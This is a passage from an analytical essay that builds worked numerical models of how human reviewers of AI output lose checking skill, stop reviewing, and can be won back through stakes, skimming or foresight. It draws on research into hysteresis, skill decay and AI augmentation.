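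The kind of checking that keeps her skilled also takes longer. If it takes three times the effort of simply reading, her exit threshold at a 2% error rate rises from 56 to 167. A stake large enough to make her check may therefore be too small to make her check this way.

Huang and Vishnoi also extend their model to include learning from the AI's answers. Studying those answers pulls a person's skill toward the AI's level even when she does none of the work herself. If that pull is as strong as forgetting, a person who delegates everything settles at half the AI's skill instead of at zero, which is still low for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

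So a reviewer can lose skill without slacking. Bauer's in-between version obscures this because a checked case causes no forgetting, so someone who checks everything keeps her skill even if she learns almost nothing from checking. The linear law shows the loss more clearly once we drop the assumption that reading is as good as writing. Suppose a careful check gives Ines 40% as much practice as doing the task herself. If she checks every change and writes none, her skill drifts from 0.9 toward 40% of that, or 0.36, and she ends up catching about 7 errors in 20. Tom, who reads everything and recognizes nothing, could have lost his skill through a longer decline of the same kind.

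With a stake of 100 and an error rate of 2%, a check is worth the effort for Ines only if her skill is at least 0.5. At the rate of forgetting assumed earlier, her skill falls below 0.5 after a little under three years. She then stops checking, even though her employer has not lowered her stake and the AI has not improved. If a check had been worth 60% as much practice as unaided work, her skill would have settled at 0.54 and she would have kept checking.

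## A worked model of losing a reviewer and winning one back

Ines checks only if she is skilled enough for checking to be worthwhile, and she stays skilled only if she checks. A small model shows how she can get stuck doing neither. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates from real reviewers.

As before, a check costs Ines 1, and she either checks a case fully or not at all. She checks if

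ε × B × s ≥ 1

where ε is the AI error rate, B is her stake and s is her checking skill. Each month her skill changes at the rate

0.2(1 − s) while she checks

−0.1(s − 0.2) while she doesn't

At her best, Ines now catches every error instead of 18 in 20. If she stops checking, her skill falls toward 0.2 rather than 0, because some of what she knows never fades. She loses half the distance to that floor in about seven months. When she starts checking again, she closes half the gap to full skill in three and a half months. The model generously treats checking as full practice. It also assumes that she considers only the current case when deciding whether to check, and not how practice now would improve her checking next year.

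In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) use the same form of skill law, including the floor, for people who choose between working alone and working with AI. They cite earlier research implying that cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months without practice, so Ines forgets rather slowly.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a similar checking rule, measured in minutes. Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it then takes 10, and an error that nobody catches takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. In the units used here, the stake is (600 − 10)/5 = 118, which gives the same threshold of 1/118, or 0.85%. Lijo's formula has no separate term for skill, but if a reviewer had become five times slower at finding errors, the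 threshold would rise to about 4.2%.

Lijo's theory predicts that people gradually check less as errors become rarer. But in an experiment, an AI model that checked AI-written briefs against company filings behaved more like Ines. Lijo told it the error rate and the costs, and it switched between checking and not checking near the break-even point. People may not switch as sharply.

### Two thresholds

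Ines starts with a stake of 40 and an AI that errs 5% of the time. In 1,000 changes she finds 50 errors, worth 2,000 to her, for 1,000 units of work. A new version of the AI then cuts the error rate to 2%. Reading everything would now be worth only 800 to her for the same work, so she stops, as she would at any error rate below 2.5%. All 20 errors in 1,000 changes now get through, where none did before.

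At an error rate of 2%, the exit threshold is 1/0.02 = 50. If the employer had raised her stake from 40 to 50 on the day the new version arrived, she would have carried on.

Once her skill has fallen all the way to 0.2, she would catch only 4 of the 20 errors. Reading 1,000 changes still takes 1,000 units of effort, so each catch must be worth 250 units, which is her re-entry threshold. If a check takes ten minutes, catching one error must be worth about 42 hours of her time, compared with a little over 8 when she was fully skilled.

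After she stops checking, the re-entry threshold rises gradually from 50 toward 250. At any moment it is 50 divided by her remaining skill, so it is 113 after a year without checking and 183 after two.

In *Economic Hysteresis with Multiple Inputs*, Göcke (2018) uses the term "band of inaction" for the range between the thresholds at which a firm enters and leaves a market. Both the price and the interest rate affect the firm's decision, but Göcke shows that they can be combined into one quantity, the present value of the investment.

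For Ines, the corresponding quantity is ε × B, the gain a fully skilled reviewer expects from one check. A skilled reviewer stops checking when this gain falls below 1, and a fully lapsed one resumes when it reaches 5. With a stake of 100, the band runs from an error rate of 1% to one of 5%. Tuck School of Business' *All Knowledge in Practice* also places the greatest danger in a middle range, where the AI is inconsistent but generally reliable, though its reason is that people are more likely to disengage there.

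According to *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, the band tends to be wider for firms with higher entry costs. The skill Ines has lost corresponds to a firm's entry cost.

Forgetting has no effect on her exit threshold, because a reviewer who has never stopped has nothing to relearn. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, found the same asymmetry in a model of a population where people work either alone or with AI and tend to copy those who do better. Experts start to adopt AI when AI-assisted work is worth more than their own, however fast they would forget. But once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, they go back to working alone only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 32% of an expert's work, at Lambiotte's default rates.

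Ines's stake can also fall even if her pay stays the same, because it is measured in units of the cost of a check. *Queue & AI* (2026) makes this cost depend on how much work is waiting. Every minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the tasks behind it, so as the queue grows, more drafts go through with no review. If a backlog doubled the cost of a check for Ines, her stake would fall from 100 to 50. An employer who raised her bonus during a busy season might see no effect for that reason alone. The reviewers in *Queue & AI* can also often tell at a glance how risky a draft is. If Ines could do this, she might keep reading the riskiest changes and so keep up some of her practice.

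### The time limit on restoring the stake

After t months without checking, Ines's skill is

s = 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.1t)

To start again at a stake of B, she needs a skill of at least 1/(εB). Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the latest moment at which that stake still works:

t = 10 ln[0.8/(1/(εB) − 0.2)]

The table gives the results for an error rate of 2%.

| New stake | Skill she needs | Works if it comes within |
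|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.98 | About a week |
| 60 | 0.83 | 2.3 months |
| 100 | 0.50 | 9.8 months |
| 150 | 0.33 | 17.9 months |
| 200 | 0.25 | 27.7 months |
| 250 or more | 0.20 | No limit |

The row for 100 matters most because that stake restores the incentive Ines had before the AI improved. A check was then worth 2 to her (0.05 × 40), and at the new error rate a stake of 100 makes it worth the same to a fully skilled reviewer (0.02 × 100). In that row, the employer has a little under ten months in which restoring the old incentive will get Ines to check again.

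If the stake rises to 100 in month 9, Ines's skill is 0.53 and a check is worth 1.05. She starts reading, each month of practice makes reading more worthwhile, and about eight months later she catches 90% of the errors. If it rises in month 11, her skill is 0.47 and a check is worth 0.93. She leaves the files unopened, and her skill keeps falling toward 0.2. A skill of 0.5 is the *basin boundary* at this stake, separating starting points that lead to the skilled outcome from those that lead to the dependent one. Huang and Vishnoi derive such a boundary for a learner who can delegate any share of her work. At a stake of 40, no skill is high enough to keep Ines checking. Raising the stake to 100 lowers the boundary to 0.5, so she resumes checking only if her skill is still above 0.5 when the stake rises.

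These deadlines depend on the assumed speed of forgetting. If Ines forgot twice as fast, every deadline in the table would come in half the time. With a half-life of one month, which is within the range Frigerio and colleagues cite, the employer would have about six weeks to offer a stake of 100 and four months to offer 200.

Lambiotte's model has a deadline too. In simulations, the value of AI-assisted work rose for a while, as it might during a period of low prices, and then returned to its old level. When the rise lasted 15 time units, the population always went back to working mostly without AI. When it lasted 17, the population did not go back within the next 400 units. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the deadline is around four months. When people forgot four times as fast, it fell only from 16 units to 11, partly because AI use still took time to spread from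 person to person. Ines stops on the first day, so her deadline depends only on how fast she forgets.

An employer who needs three months to notice the problem and approve the money has to begin three months earlier. Gan and Gan make a similar calculation for an organization whose automated checker breaks down. If its staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to help, a capability of 1 falls to 0.729 by the last decision before the training takes effect. To have 1 at that point, the organization must start with 1.372. Ines's skill can't exceed 1, so she can't build up a reserve like this, and her employer can only act sooner or offer more.

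Her approval record does not change when the deadline passes. Among the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed, those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. An employer could learn from such data who is making less effort, but not how much skill they have left.

To find that out, the employer would have to test Ines on known errors and pay her enough to try. If she caught 50 out of 100, the standard error would be 5 percentage points. At that level she loses about 3 points a month, so the employer could tell how many months into her decline she was, give or take about three. The employer would have to plant the errors, because at an error rate of 2%, it takes about 5,000 real changes to produce 100.

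### What if she keeps going for a while?

The formula for the deadline doesn't include Ines's relearning rate of 0.2 per month, because she gives up at the first case that isn't worth checking.

In Lambiotte's model, the return threshold depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. If they relearn twice as fast, they return once AI-assisted work is worth less than 49% of expert work, instead of 32%. If they forget four times as fast, the threshold doesn't change. This is because people reconsider only occasionally, so someone who gives up AI keeps working alone for a while, even though it yields little, and improves in the meantime. People in Lambiotte's model can return even after losing all their skill, whereas no stake would be high enough to bring Ines back if her skill fell to zero.

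So a lot depends on whether real reviewers would keep checking for a while when it isn't worth the effort. From a skill of 0.2, Ines would need about ten weeks of steady reading to get back to 0.5, after which a stake of 100 is enough to keep her reading.

She might keep checking for ten weeks because she overestimates her skill. A reviewer who has stopped checking gets no feedback on how much she has forgotten. If she thinks she is as good as ever, she expects to gain 2 per check at a stake of 100, so she starts reading again however much skill she has lost. At first she catches 4 errors in 1,000 changes instead of 20. She can't tell whether she has become worse or the AI has become better, and either would be a reason to stop. But she has to read hundreds of changes before she notices that she is catching few errors, and reading them gives her practice. The overconfidence that Agarwal and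 colleagues found in fact-checkers could help an employer who acts late.

An employer can also get Ines through the ten weeks by temporarily raising the stake. If her skill has fallen to 0.2, a stake of 250 gets her to start checking. The stake can drop to 100 after about ten weeks and to 60 after about eight months, and she will keep checking. It can never go back to 40, because even a fully skilled reviewer stops checking at that stake.

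### When the cause of nominal oversight changes

While Ines's stake is 40 and the AI errs 2% of the time, her nominal oversight is incentive-caused, however long it lasts. After five years her skill is close to 0.2, but a fully skilled reviewer in her place wouldn't check either, so the low stake is still enough to explain the unopened files.

Suppose the employer raises the stake to 100 after a year. A fully skilled reviewer would now gain 2 from each check, but Ines, at a skill of 0.44, would gain only 0.88, so she still reads nothing. Her nominal oversight is now skill-caused, like Ruth's, although her skill is the same as the day before. If the employer had raised the stake after six months, her skill would have been 0.64 and she would have started reading. Her nominal oversight would have ended without ever being skill-caused.

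The reason Ines doesn't read therefore changes on the day the stake passes 50, but only if she has already missed the deadline for the new stake. If her employer had asked beforehand why she had stopped reading, the correct answer would have been that it wasn't worth her while. He could then raise the stake and find that she still doesn't read, because her skill is too low, which his question could not have uncovered. He would learn more by checking whether her present skill is above 1/(εB) at the stake he plans to offer.

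If he gives up and cuts the stake back to 40, her nominal oversight is incentive-caused again.

### Bringing back the less accurate AI

The employer might instead go back to the old AI, with its 5% error rate. Ines's decision depends only on ε × B, so this has the same effect as raising her stake to 100, and the same 9.8-month deadline applies.

After the deadline, going back to the old AI lets more errors through than staying with the new one. The old AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 changes, and Ines used to catch them all. With fully decayed skill she would catch only 10, worth a total of 400 to her, and reading the changes would take 1,000 units of work. So she doesn't read them, and all 50 errors get through, compared with 20 under the new AI.

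At a stake of 40, a skilled reviewer checks whenever the AI errs at least 2.5% of the time. A reviewer whose skill has fully decayed starts checking again only if the error rate reaches 1/(40 × 0.2), or 12.5%. At error rates between those two figures, a skilled reviewer would keep checking, while a lapsed one with the same stake and the same AI would not resume.

Even the 12.5% assumes that Ines learns about the errors. She doesn't open the files, so she has to hear from someone else, perhaps from users who complain, that the AI has become worse. If she still believes that the error rate is 2%, she will keep approving when it is 12.5% or 20%.

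This makes hysteresis in the error rate harder to escape than hysteresis in the stake, because an employer can announce that the stake has risen. Frigerio and colleagues find a similar loop in their population model. People take up AI suddenly when its benefit rises past one level, and drop it only when the benefit falls below a much lower level.

### What the employer can afford

Suppose company pay rules cap the employer's offer at 150 per error. What he has to do then depends on how long Ines has been away.

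In about the first week, a stake just above the exit threshold, such as 51, is enough to win the reviewer back, because only the incentive needs correcting.

From then until nearly 18 months, only a stake larger than the one that would have kept her checking will bring her back, because it has to make up for the skill she has lost as well as the effort of checking. He can most easily draw the wrong conclusion during this period. If he offers 60 after six months and nothing happens, he may decide that Ines doesn't respond to incentives, when 80 would have worked.

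After 18 months, no stake he can afford is enough, so he has to try something else, such as training, paying for effort or planting errors.

An employer would probably find it worthwhile to exceed that ceiling for a month. Suppose the whole stake is a bounty for each error Ines catches. At full skill she catches 20 errors per 1,000 changes, so a bounty of 50 earns her 1,000 units. At a skill of 0.2 she catches only 4, so it takes a bounty of 250 to earn her the same amount. The employer at first pays the same total for 4 caught errors as he would for 20, and if each error costs him 150, he loses money on a bounty of 250. But Ines needs less than a month of checking to get from 0.2 to 0.33, and from then on a bounty of 150 is enough. An employer who could exceed his limit for that month would therefore win her back.

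In this model, raising the stake fails to win the reviewer back only if the stake has a limit that nobody can exceed, even briefly. Pay scales can impose such a limit. A stake made up mostly of conscience or reputation can also have one, because an employer can't simply decide to raise it fivefold. The reviewer would also be harder to win back if she relearned more slowly than the model assumes.

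The floor of 0.2 is the most important figure here, because the re-entry threshold after full decay is 50 divided by the floor. If Ines permanently kept half of her skill, 100 would always be enough to bring her back, but if she kept only a tenth, it would take 500. Frigerio and colleagues treat the floor as changeable, since people who keep practicing while they use AI retain more skill.

With no floor, the stake she needs doubles about every seven months and never levels off. After five years, it would equal the effort of about 20,000 checks. If each check takes ten minutes, catching a single error would have to be worth more to her than a year and a half of full-time work.

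## When the loop has one resting point and when it has two

Ines gets stuck partly because she can only check a case fully or skip it. Real reviewers can also skim, which gives them a little practice and may be enough to keep them from losing most of their skill. Whether hysteresis still occurs when reviewers can skim depends on how sharply effort and skill respond to each other.

### Counting the crossings

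The loop can be drawn as two curves on a graph with skill along the bottom and effort up the side. One curve shows how much effort Ines chooses at each level of skill. The other shows the skill she would end up with if she kept up each level of effort for years. Where the curves cross, she chooses exactly the effort that maintains her skill, so neither her skill nor her effort changes.

If the curves cross once, Ines's skill settles at that point wherever it starts, and an employer who restores the old stake eventually restores her old skill. Hysteresis requires more than one crossing, and normally three. In the all-or-nothing model with a stake of 100, effort jumps from nothing to full at a skill of 0.5, so the curves cross at skills of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Ines settles at 0.2 if she starts below 0.5, the basin boundary, and at 1 if she starts above it.

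To see whether a crossing is stable, suppose Ines is at it and some extra practice raises her skill by 0.01, which leads her to choose slightly more effort. She slips back if that effort can sustain an increase of only 0.005, and keeps climbing if it can sustain 0.02. The *loop gain* is the increase she can sustain divided by the increase she started with, which is 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. It is below 1 at a stable crossing and above 1 at a basin boundary, so two stable outcomes are possible only if the gain exceeds 1 somewhere between them.

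Cell biologists use the same test to find out whether a cell can switch between two lasting states. They cut the feedback loop on paper, plot its output against its input, and look for the points where the two are equal, as *Crosstalk and Signaling Switches in Mitogen-Activated Protein Kinase Cascades* describes. According to *Ultrasensitive response motifs*, a self-reinforcing loop needs a steep, S-shaped response in at least one of its two halves to have two stable states. For the protein NF-κB in a model of cancer cells, *Phase-Space Distance Between Stationary States Modulates Phenotypic Plasticity in Breast Cancer* reports a gain of 0.75 and 0.78 at the two stable levels, 1.13 at the unstable level between them, and exactly 1 at the folds.

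### Ines learns to skim

Suppose Ines can give a case any share e of her full attention, and catches an error with probability e × s. Her cost is e²/2, so a first glance is almost free and each further bit of attention costs more than the last. She adds attention until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which gives

e = ε × B × s, up to a maximum of 1

Her skill now changes at a mixture of the two earlier rates:

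0.2e(1 − s) − 0.1(1 − e)(s − 0.2)

As before, her stake is 40 and the error rate drops from 5% to 2%. On the first day she cuts her attention to 80% instead of stopping. She then loses a little skill, cuts her attention a little more, and settles at a skill of 0.85 and an effort of 0.68.

She has no second resting point to fall into. If we write A for ε × B and put her chosen effort into the skill equation, the rate of change is

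0.02 + (0.18A − 0.1)s − 0.1As²

This is positive when skill is zero and its graph bends downward, so it can pass through zero only once as skill rises. That holds at every stake too low for full attention. At higher stakes she settles at full skill. The table shows where she settles at an error rate of 2%.

| Stake | Effort | Skill | Errors caught out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 | 1 | 20 |
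| 40 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.3 |

These figures are the same whether the stake has been falling or rising. If the employer raises the stake back to 100, she returns to full attention and full skill, even if her skill has dropped to 0.2. From that level, she first gives each case 40% of her attention, reaches a skill of 0.5 in under four months, and catches 90% of the errors within a year. In the all-or-nothing model, the same increase at the same skill would have no effect.

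The loop still makes a fall in the stake more damaging. When the stake falls from 40 to 30, her effort first drops from 0.68 to 0.51, then to 0.39 as she loses skill. At a stake of 20 her review is close to nominal oversight, so an employer who finds reviewers catching almost nothing can't conclude that they are stuck.

Partial effort also makes it harder to separate errors missed because of weak incentives from errors missed because of lost skill. At a stake of 20, a fully skilled reviewer would give each case 40% of her attention and catch 8 of 20 errors. The low stake therefore accounts for 12 of the errors Ines misses, and her lost skill accounts for another 6 or 7.

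### What makes the response steep

Suppose that getting into a case, such as a change to unfamiliar code, takes Ines a fixed amount of effort, however much attention she then gives it. She will skip a case entirely if the most she could gain from it is less than that amount. Full attention takes another 0.5.

| Fixed cost of getting into a case | She eventually stops if the stake is below | Once fully lapsed, she restarts at |
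|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never stops completely | Not applicable |
| 0.01 | 18 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 27 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 250 |

Any fixed cost, however small, makes the two threshold stakes differ. With a fixed cost of 0.5, the thresholds match those of the all-or-nothing model, because a case is worth opening only if it is worth the reviewer's full attention. A very small fixed cost matters less, since it causes hysteresis only at stakes where she would hardly check anyway.

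With a fixed cost of 0.2 and a stake of 40, Ines's skill can still settle at 0.85, but the basin boundary is now at 0.79, and a month away from reviewing would take her below it. At a stake of 35, she would at first keep checking with about 70% of her attention, but after about five months her skill would have fallen too far and she would stop. An employer who cut the stake and saw her still checking after three months might wrongly conclude that the cut had done no harm.

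Skill can also steepen the response by making attention easier, since experienced reviewers read faster. Suppose that with half the skill, Ines finds the same amount of attention twice as hard. Her effort then varies with the square of her skill. With the rates used here, this falls just short of creating a second resting point. If the stake drops from 47 to 44, her skill eventually falls from 0.81 to 0.38, and it recovers if the stake returns to 47. But the climb from 0.4 to 0.7 alone would take about 40 years, so no employer could tell the decline from a permanent loss. At a stake of 60, the same climb would take about two and a half years. If attention were four times as hard at half the skill, there would be two resting points at any stake between 50 and about 124.

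In Krakauer's model of reliance on tools, the response is steep because the temptation to hand work over rises once competence falls below a set level. Steepness can also come from people copying one another, as in Lambiotte's model, even though each person's skill there follows a linear law.

Economists studying poverty have met the same condition. Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, in *Poverty Traps*, point out that poverty can lower a person's earning capacity without creating a trap, because earnings may still settle at a single level. A trap requires something like an investment that people can't make in small pieces, or returns that rise with scale. They add that if there are two resting points, one large transfer can lift a family out of poverty for good, but a family with only a single, low resting point needs continuing support.

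The same goes for Ines. With no fixed cost and a stake of 20, a year at a stake of 100 would restore most of her skill, but she would drift back to 0.44 afterward. Hysteresis makes a lapsed reviewer's skill harder to restore, but it also lets a temporary raise in the stake produce a lasting recovery in some cases, as in the all-or-nothing model.

### When losing skill makes people work harder

Ines tries less as she loses skill, because her attention then catches fewer errors. Economists call skill and effort *complements* when more of one makes the other more valuable. They can also be *substitutes*, in which case someone with less skill makes up for it by working harder.

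*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) treats skill and effort as substitutes in its basic model, where a worker produces something with an AI's help. In the simplest version, output depends on the sum of skill, effort and AI assistance. Each addition to the sum is worth less than the one before, while each unit of effort is equally burdensome, so beyond some total, more effort isn't worthwhile. The worker puts in just enough effort to reach that total. If the total is 10 and the AI provides 4, a worker whose skill provides 3 puts in 3 units of effort. If her skill falls to 1, she puts in 5.

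This feedback helps prevent a trap because a reviewer who loses skill puts in more effort, which rebuilds her skill. More AI assistance still lowers her effort and therefore her skill, but her skill tends to settle around only one level.

For reviewers who respond to a stake, skill and attention are more likely to be complements than substitutes. A reviewer can approve a file without reading it, and if her attention has become less useful, she has less reason to give it. A writer whose skill has declined still has to hand in a report, so she may spend longer on it. A reviewer who holds herself to a fixed standard, such as catching nine errors in ten, would behave more like the writer and read more closely as her skill declined.

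Aouad and colleagues get a different result when they make the AI unreliable and let workers differ in how well they judge its output. The AI now either does its part or provides nothing. A worker judges whether the output is good before choosing her effort. With no skill she is right half the time, and her judgment improves as her skill grows. To support this assumption, Aouad and colleagues cite a study in which workers with more experience in a field judged an algorithm's output more accurately.

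Suppose the AI does the whole job 90% of the time and fails completely the other 10%, and that a unit of effort is a loss to the worker half as large as the gain it produces when the AI has failed. An unskilled worker can't tell when the AI has failed. Her effort would be useful only one time in ten, which is too rarely to justify it, so she makes none. A skilled worker who recognizes every failure steps in when one occurs. If her skill covers 60% of the job, she supplies the other 40% through effort on one task in ten, for an average effort of 0.04 per task.

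Aouad and colleagues call this an effort-skill reversal, because the more skilled worker now puts in more effort. If everyone judged the AI's output equally well, effort would again fall as skill rose.

### Two peaks, but people keep moving

Aouad and colleagues divide skill into steps to find out what the reversal does to a population. A worker moves up a step at a rate that rises with her effort, and forgetting moves her down a step at a constant rate. In the long run, the ratio of workers on one step to workers on the step below equals the lower step's upward rate divided by the downward rate. A step therefore has more workers than the one below it wherever the lower step's upward rate is higher than the downward rate.

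Suppose there are three steps: an unskilled worker who never makes an effort, the worker above who covers 60% of the job, and an expert who covers 80%. The upward rate is 0.01 per month plus the worker's average effort, and the downward rate is 0.03. The middle step then has a third as many people as the bottom one, because unskilled workers climb at 0.01 and workers in the middle fall at 0.03. The top step has five thirds as many as the middle one, because workers in the middle climb at 0.05 and experts fall at 0.03. About 53% of people are unskilled, 18% are in the middle and 29% are experts.

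Two resting points arise easily in this model because skill responds very sharply to effort. Forgetting doesn't slow down as skill falls, so a worker whose effort is slightly too low tends to drift all the way to the bottom, while one whose effort is slightly higher tends to drift to the top. For both resting points to exist, effort then only has to rise with skill somewhere along the way. The theorem shows that this happens when the AI is capable enough and certain conditions hold, but only for some rate of forgetting and some set of skill steps.

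A very accurate AI makes the split less likely. If the AI in the example worked 99% of the time, the middle worker's average effort would fall to 0.004 and her upward rate to 0.014, less than half the rate of forgetting. Even perfect judges would get too little practice, so the peak at the top would disappear, leaving about 67% of people unskilled and 10% expert.

Imperfect judgment would create another problem. Suppose the AI fails 2% of the time and a worker judges its output correctly 90% of the time. When she suspects a failure, the chance of a real one is only about 16%, because most of her suspicions fall on good output. If effort is as burdensome as assumed here, her judgment would need to be right at least 98% of the time before her suspicions were worth acting on. If nobody judges that well, nobody makes an effort, and nothing sustains the skilled group.

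Where the split does occur, no individual is stuck on one side of it, because the upward and downward rates are always above zero, even for someone who makes no effort. In the three-step example, an unskilled worker takes 15 years on average to reach the top, and an expert takes about 10 years to reach the bottom. The percentages also describe how any one person would divide her time over a long enough life, wherever she started. Fifteen years is a large part of a career, but this is slow movement rather than hysteresis. If unskilled workers could never move up without effort, the split would vanish, because everyone would eventually fall to the bottom and stay there.

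Blume, Durlauf and Lukina (2020), in *Poverty traps in Markov models of the evolution of wealth*, study how chance events affect a system that would otherwise have several resting points. Chance moves families between levels of wealth over the generations, whereas they would otherwise stay for good at the level their starting point led to. When the disturbances are small, nearly all families typically end up near one level in the long run, so the distribution of wealth may have a single peak even when there is a real trap. They conclude that looking for several peaks is a poor way to find poverty traps.

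Chance could also free Ines, for example if a project happened to make her check everything for long enough to pass the basin boundary. So if an employer tests a whole department once and finds one group of strong reviewers and one of weak ones, he can't tell whether the weak ones are stuck. He would have to retest the same people over several years and see who moved from one group to the other.

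## Whether foresight prevents the loss

So far, Ines has decided whether to check based only on the case in front of her. Suppose she also knows how fast her skill fades and returns, and considers how practice today will help her check later cases.

Foresight hardly changes when she stops. If the AI errs 2% of the time and Ines expects the stake to stay below 50, her exit threshold in the worked model, she gains nothing by keeping in practice, so the threshold doesn't move. (If she expected the stake to recover soon, she might keep checking at a loss for a while.)

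It makes a large difference to whether she comes back. With a skill of 0.2 and a stake of 100, she reads at a loss for the first ten weeks or so, but a little over five months after she started, her gains have made up for it. If she expects to stay in the job longer than that, it pays her to start reading. Writing A for ε × B again, her total gain from T months of steady checking is proportional to

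(A − 1)T − 4A(1 − e^(−0.2T))

The table gives the stake at which this total reaches zero.

| How far ahead Ines looks | Re-entry threshold after full decay |
|---|---|
| The current case only | 250 |
| 1 month | 182 |
| 3 months | 125 |
| 6 months | 94 |
| 1 year | 72 |
| 5 years | 54 |

If Ines expects five more years in the job, the gap between her two thresholds shrinks from 200 to about 4, and the hysteresis almost disappears. A contractor with three months left would still need 125. Ines also has to believe that the stake will last, which may be hard if her employer has cut it before.

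But employers, not reviewers, set the stakes and workloads, and an employer who looks ahead may decide that the skill isn't worth the cost of keeping it.

### Giving up skill on purpose

Caosun and Aral model a decision-maker who understands the linear skill law described earlier and chooses what share u of a worker's tasks to hand to AI. The aim is to maximize all future output, with later output counting for less. At any moment,

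output = (1 − u) × skill + (α + β × skill − γu) × u

The first part is the work the person still does herself. In the second part, α is what the AI adds no matter who uses it, and β measures how much its contribution depends on the user's judgment. The γ term reduces the gain from each further task she hands over, because she hands over the easiest ones first. A tool that fills in report templates has a high α and a low β. An AI used for client strategy has a low α and a high β, because it adds little unless the consultant knows what to ask.

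If β is 1, the AI adds the same amount for everyone. A unit of skill produces one unit of output per year, but it fades at rate k, and the decision-maker discounts the future at rate r. The unit is therefore worth 1/(r + k) today, or 2.5 with k at 0.3 and r at 0.1. Someone whose potential is 1 gives up 0.3 units of skill per year by handing over all the work, and those units are worth 0.75. In this case, a decision-maker with full foresight uses the AI only if α is above 0.75, and then hands over a share of (α − 0.75)/(2γ).

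Skill eventually settles at 1 − u. Putting this into the output formula gives a long-run output of

1 + (α − 0.75)(α − 1.25)/(4γ)

Without AI, the worker's output would be 1. If α is between 0.75 and 1.25, the worker ends up producing less than before, even though whoever chose the AI foresaw the drop exactly. Caosun and Aral call this *steady-state loss*.

When α = 1 and γ = 1, the decision-maker hands over an eighth of the work, and output immediately rises to 1.11. It falls below 1 after almost seven years and settles at 0.98. Total discounted output is still 1.6% higher than without AI, because the early gains count for more than the later loss. When γ is 0.15, it is profitable to hand over more of the work, so the AI gets 83% of it. Output jumps to 1.73, also falls below 1 after almost seven years, and settles about 10% below its level before AI. An employer who judged either deployment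 by its first five years of output would call it a success.

Telling this decision-maker about skill loss would change nothing, because the calculation already includes it. Greater patience would narrow the range between the two thresholds. At r = 0.33, the range runs from about 0.48 to 1.52. As r approaches zero, both thresholds approach 1 and the range disappears.

The thresholds also depend on the assumption that the AI never improves. If α rose from 1 to 1.5 within the seven years, the long-run loss might never appear. The worker can also recover in this version. If she stopped using AI, she would regain half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years.

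### Managers who leave before the skill does

Caosun and Aral define the *augmentation trap* as a deployment that leaves the worker with a lower lifetime value than if AI had never arrived. A worker who sets her own AI use can't fall into this trap, because she could have declined to use AI. But a manager who sets it for her may leave before her skill fades.

The paper compares a worker planning ten years ahead with a manager planning three years ahead, for an AI with α at 0.8 and β at 1.3. The manager hands over nearly twice as much of the worker's work as she would herself. The paper doesn't give her lifetime value for this example, but it follows from the paper's equations, as does the table row for a manager planning two years ahead.

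| Who sets the AI use | Share handed over in the long run | Long-run skill | Worker's lifetime value (10 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker, ten-year horizon | 0.14 | 0.86 | 10.25 |
| A manager, three-year horizon | 0.26 | 0.75 | 10.07 |
| A manager, two-year horizon | 0.30 | 0.70 | 9.91 |

When the manager plans three years ahead, the worker loses most of what she could have gained from AI, but she is still slightly better off than without it. She falls into the trap of being worse off with AI only when the manager plans less than about two and a half years ahead.

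That assumes her skill is worth nothing to her outside this job. It may also help her find another employer or work on her own projects, and the firm has no reason to count that value. If it is even 4% of what the skill produces on the job, the three-year manager puts her in the trap as well.

### Experts who keep their skill and novices who lose it

When β is below 1, AI helps less skilled workers more, so they hand over more of their work, lose more skill, and then hand over still more. Experts gain little from AI and stay in practice. If this feedback is strong enough, the model has two stable outcomes. In Caosun and Aral's example, where potential is 5, workers who start with skill below about 1.67 fall to zero, while those who start above it reach 5.

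The boundary of 1.67 is correct only for a decision-maker who puts no value on future skill. Such a person hands over a share of (2.5 − 0.7 × skill)/2 of the work. At a skill of 1.67 that share is two thirds, which is exactly the amount that keeps skill at 1.67. But the example gives the decision-maker a discount rate of 0.1, and the learning rate is also 0.1, so a unit of skill is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5. Full-time practice adds 0.5 units a year compared with none, which is worth 2.5. Using the AI can't gain more than that for anyone, since even the first tasks a complete novice hands over add output at a rate of only 2.5. A decision-maker with this much foresight would never use the AI, and novices would reach full potential too.

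With a three-year horizon, the outcome again depends on the worker's starting skill, but only near-beginners, those below about 0.25, fall to zero. Caosun and Aral are therefore right that a shorter horizon can reverse the outcome for the same worker. In this example, though, foresight prevents most of the loss, and a ten-year horizon prevents all of it.

When β is above 1, the feedback reverses. Skilled workers get more from AI and use it more, which lowers their skill, while less skilled workers use it less and improve, so people with the same potential end up at the same skill level. Caosun and Aral expect β to be higher where people evaluate and reshape the AI's output than where they simply accept it. A reviewer who reads the output carefully is closer to the first case, but Caosun and Aral warn that β can gradually fall as users come to trust the tool.

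### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan assume there is no short-sighted manager. The organization in their main example bears the full harm of every error it misses and knows how fast its staff lose skill. Staff look for errors with an automated checker that sometimes breaks down, and the organization decides how much practice and training to pay for.

Information from different sources adds up in this model. If K is the capability that trained staff contribute and G is what the checker contributes, the share of errors they detect together is

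Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 0.25 stands for what people could detect without special training, and 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%. The weaker checker has a G of 2.25 and the stronger one a G of 16. During a breakdown G is zero.

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Staff capability (K) after a long period without breakdowns | 5.12 | 0.48 |
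| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
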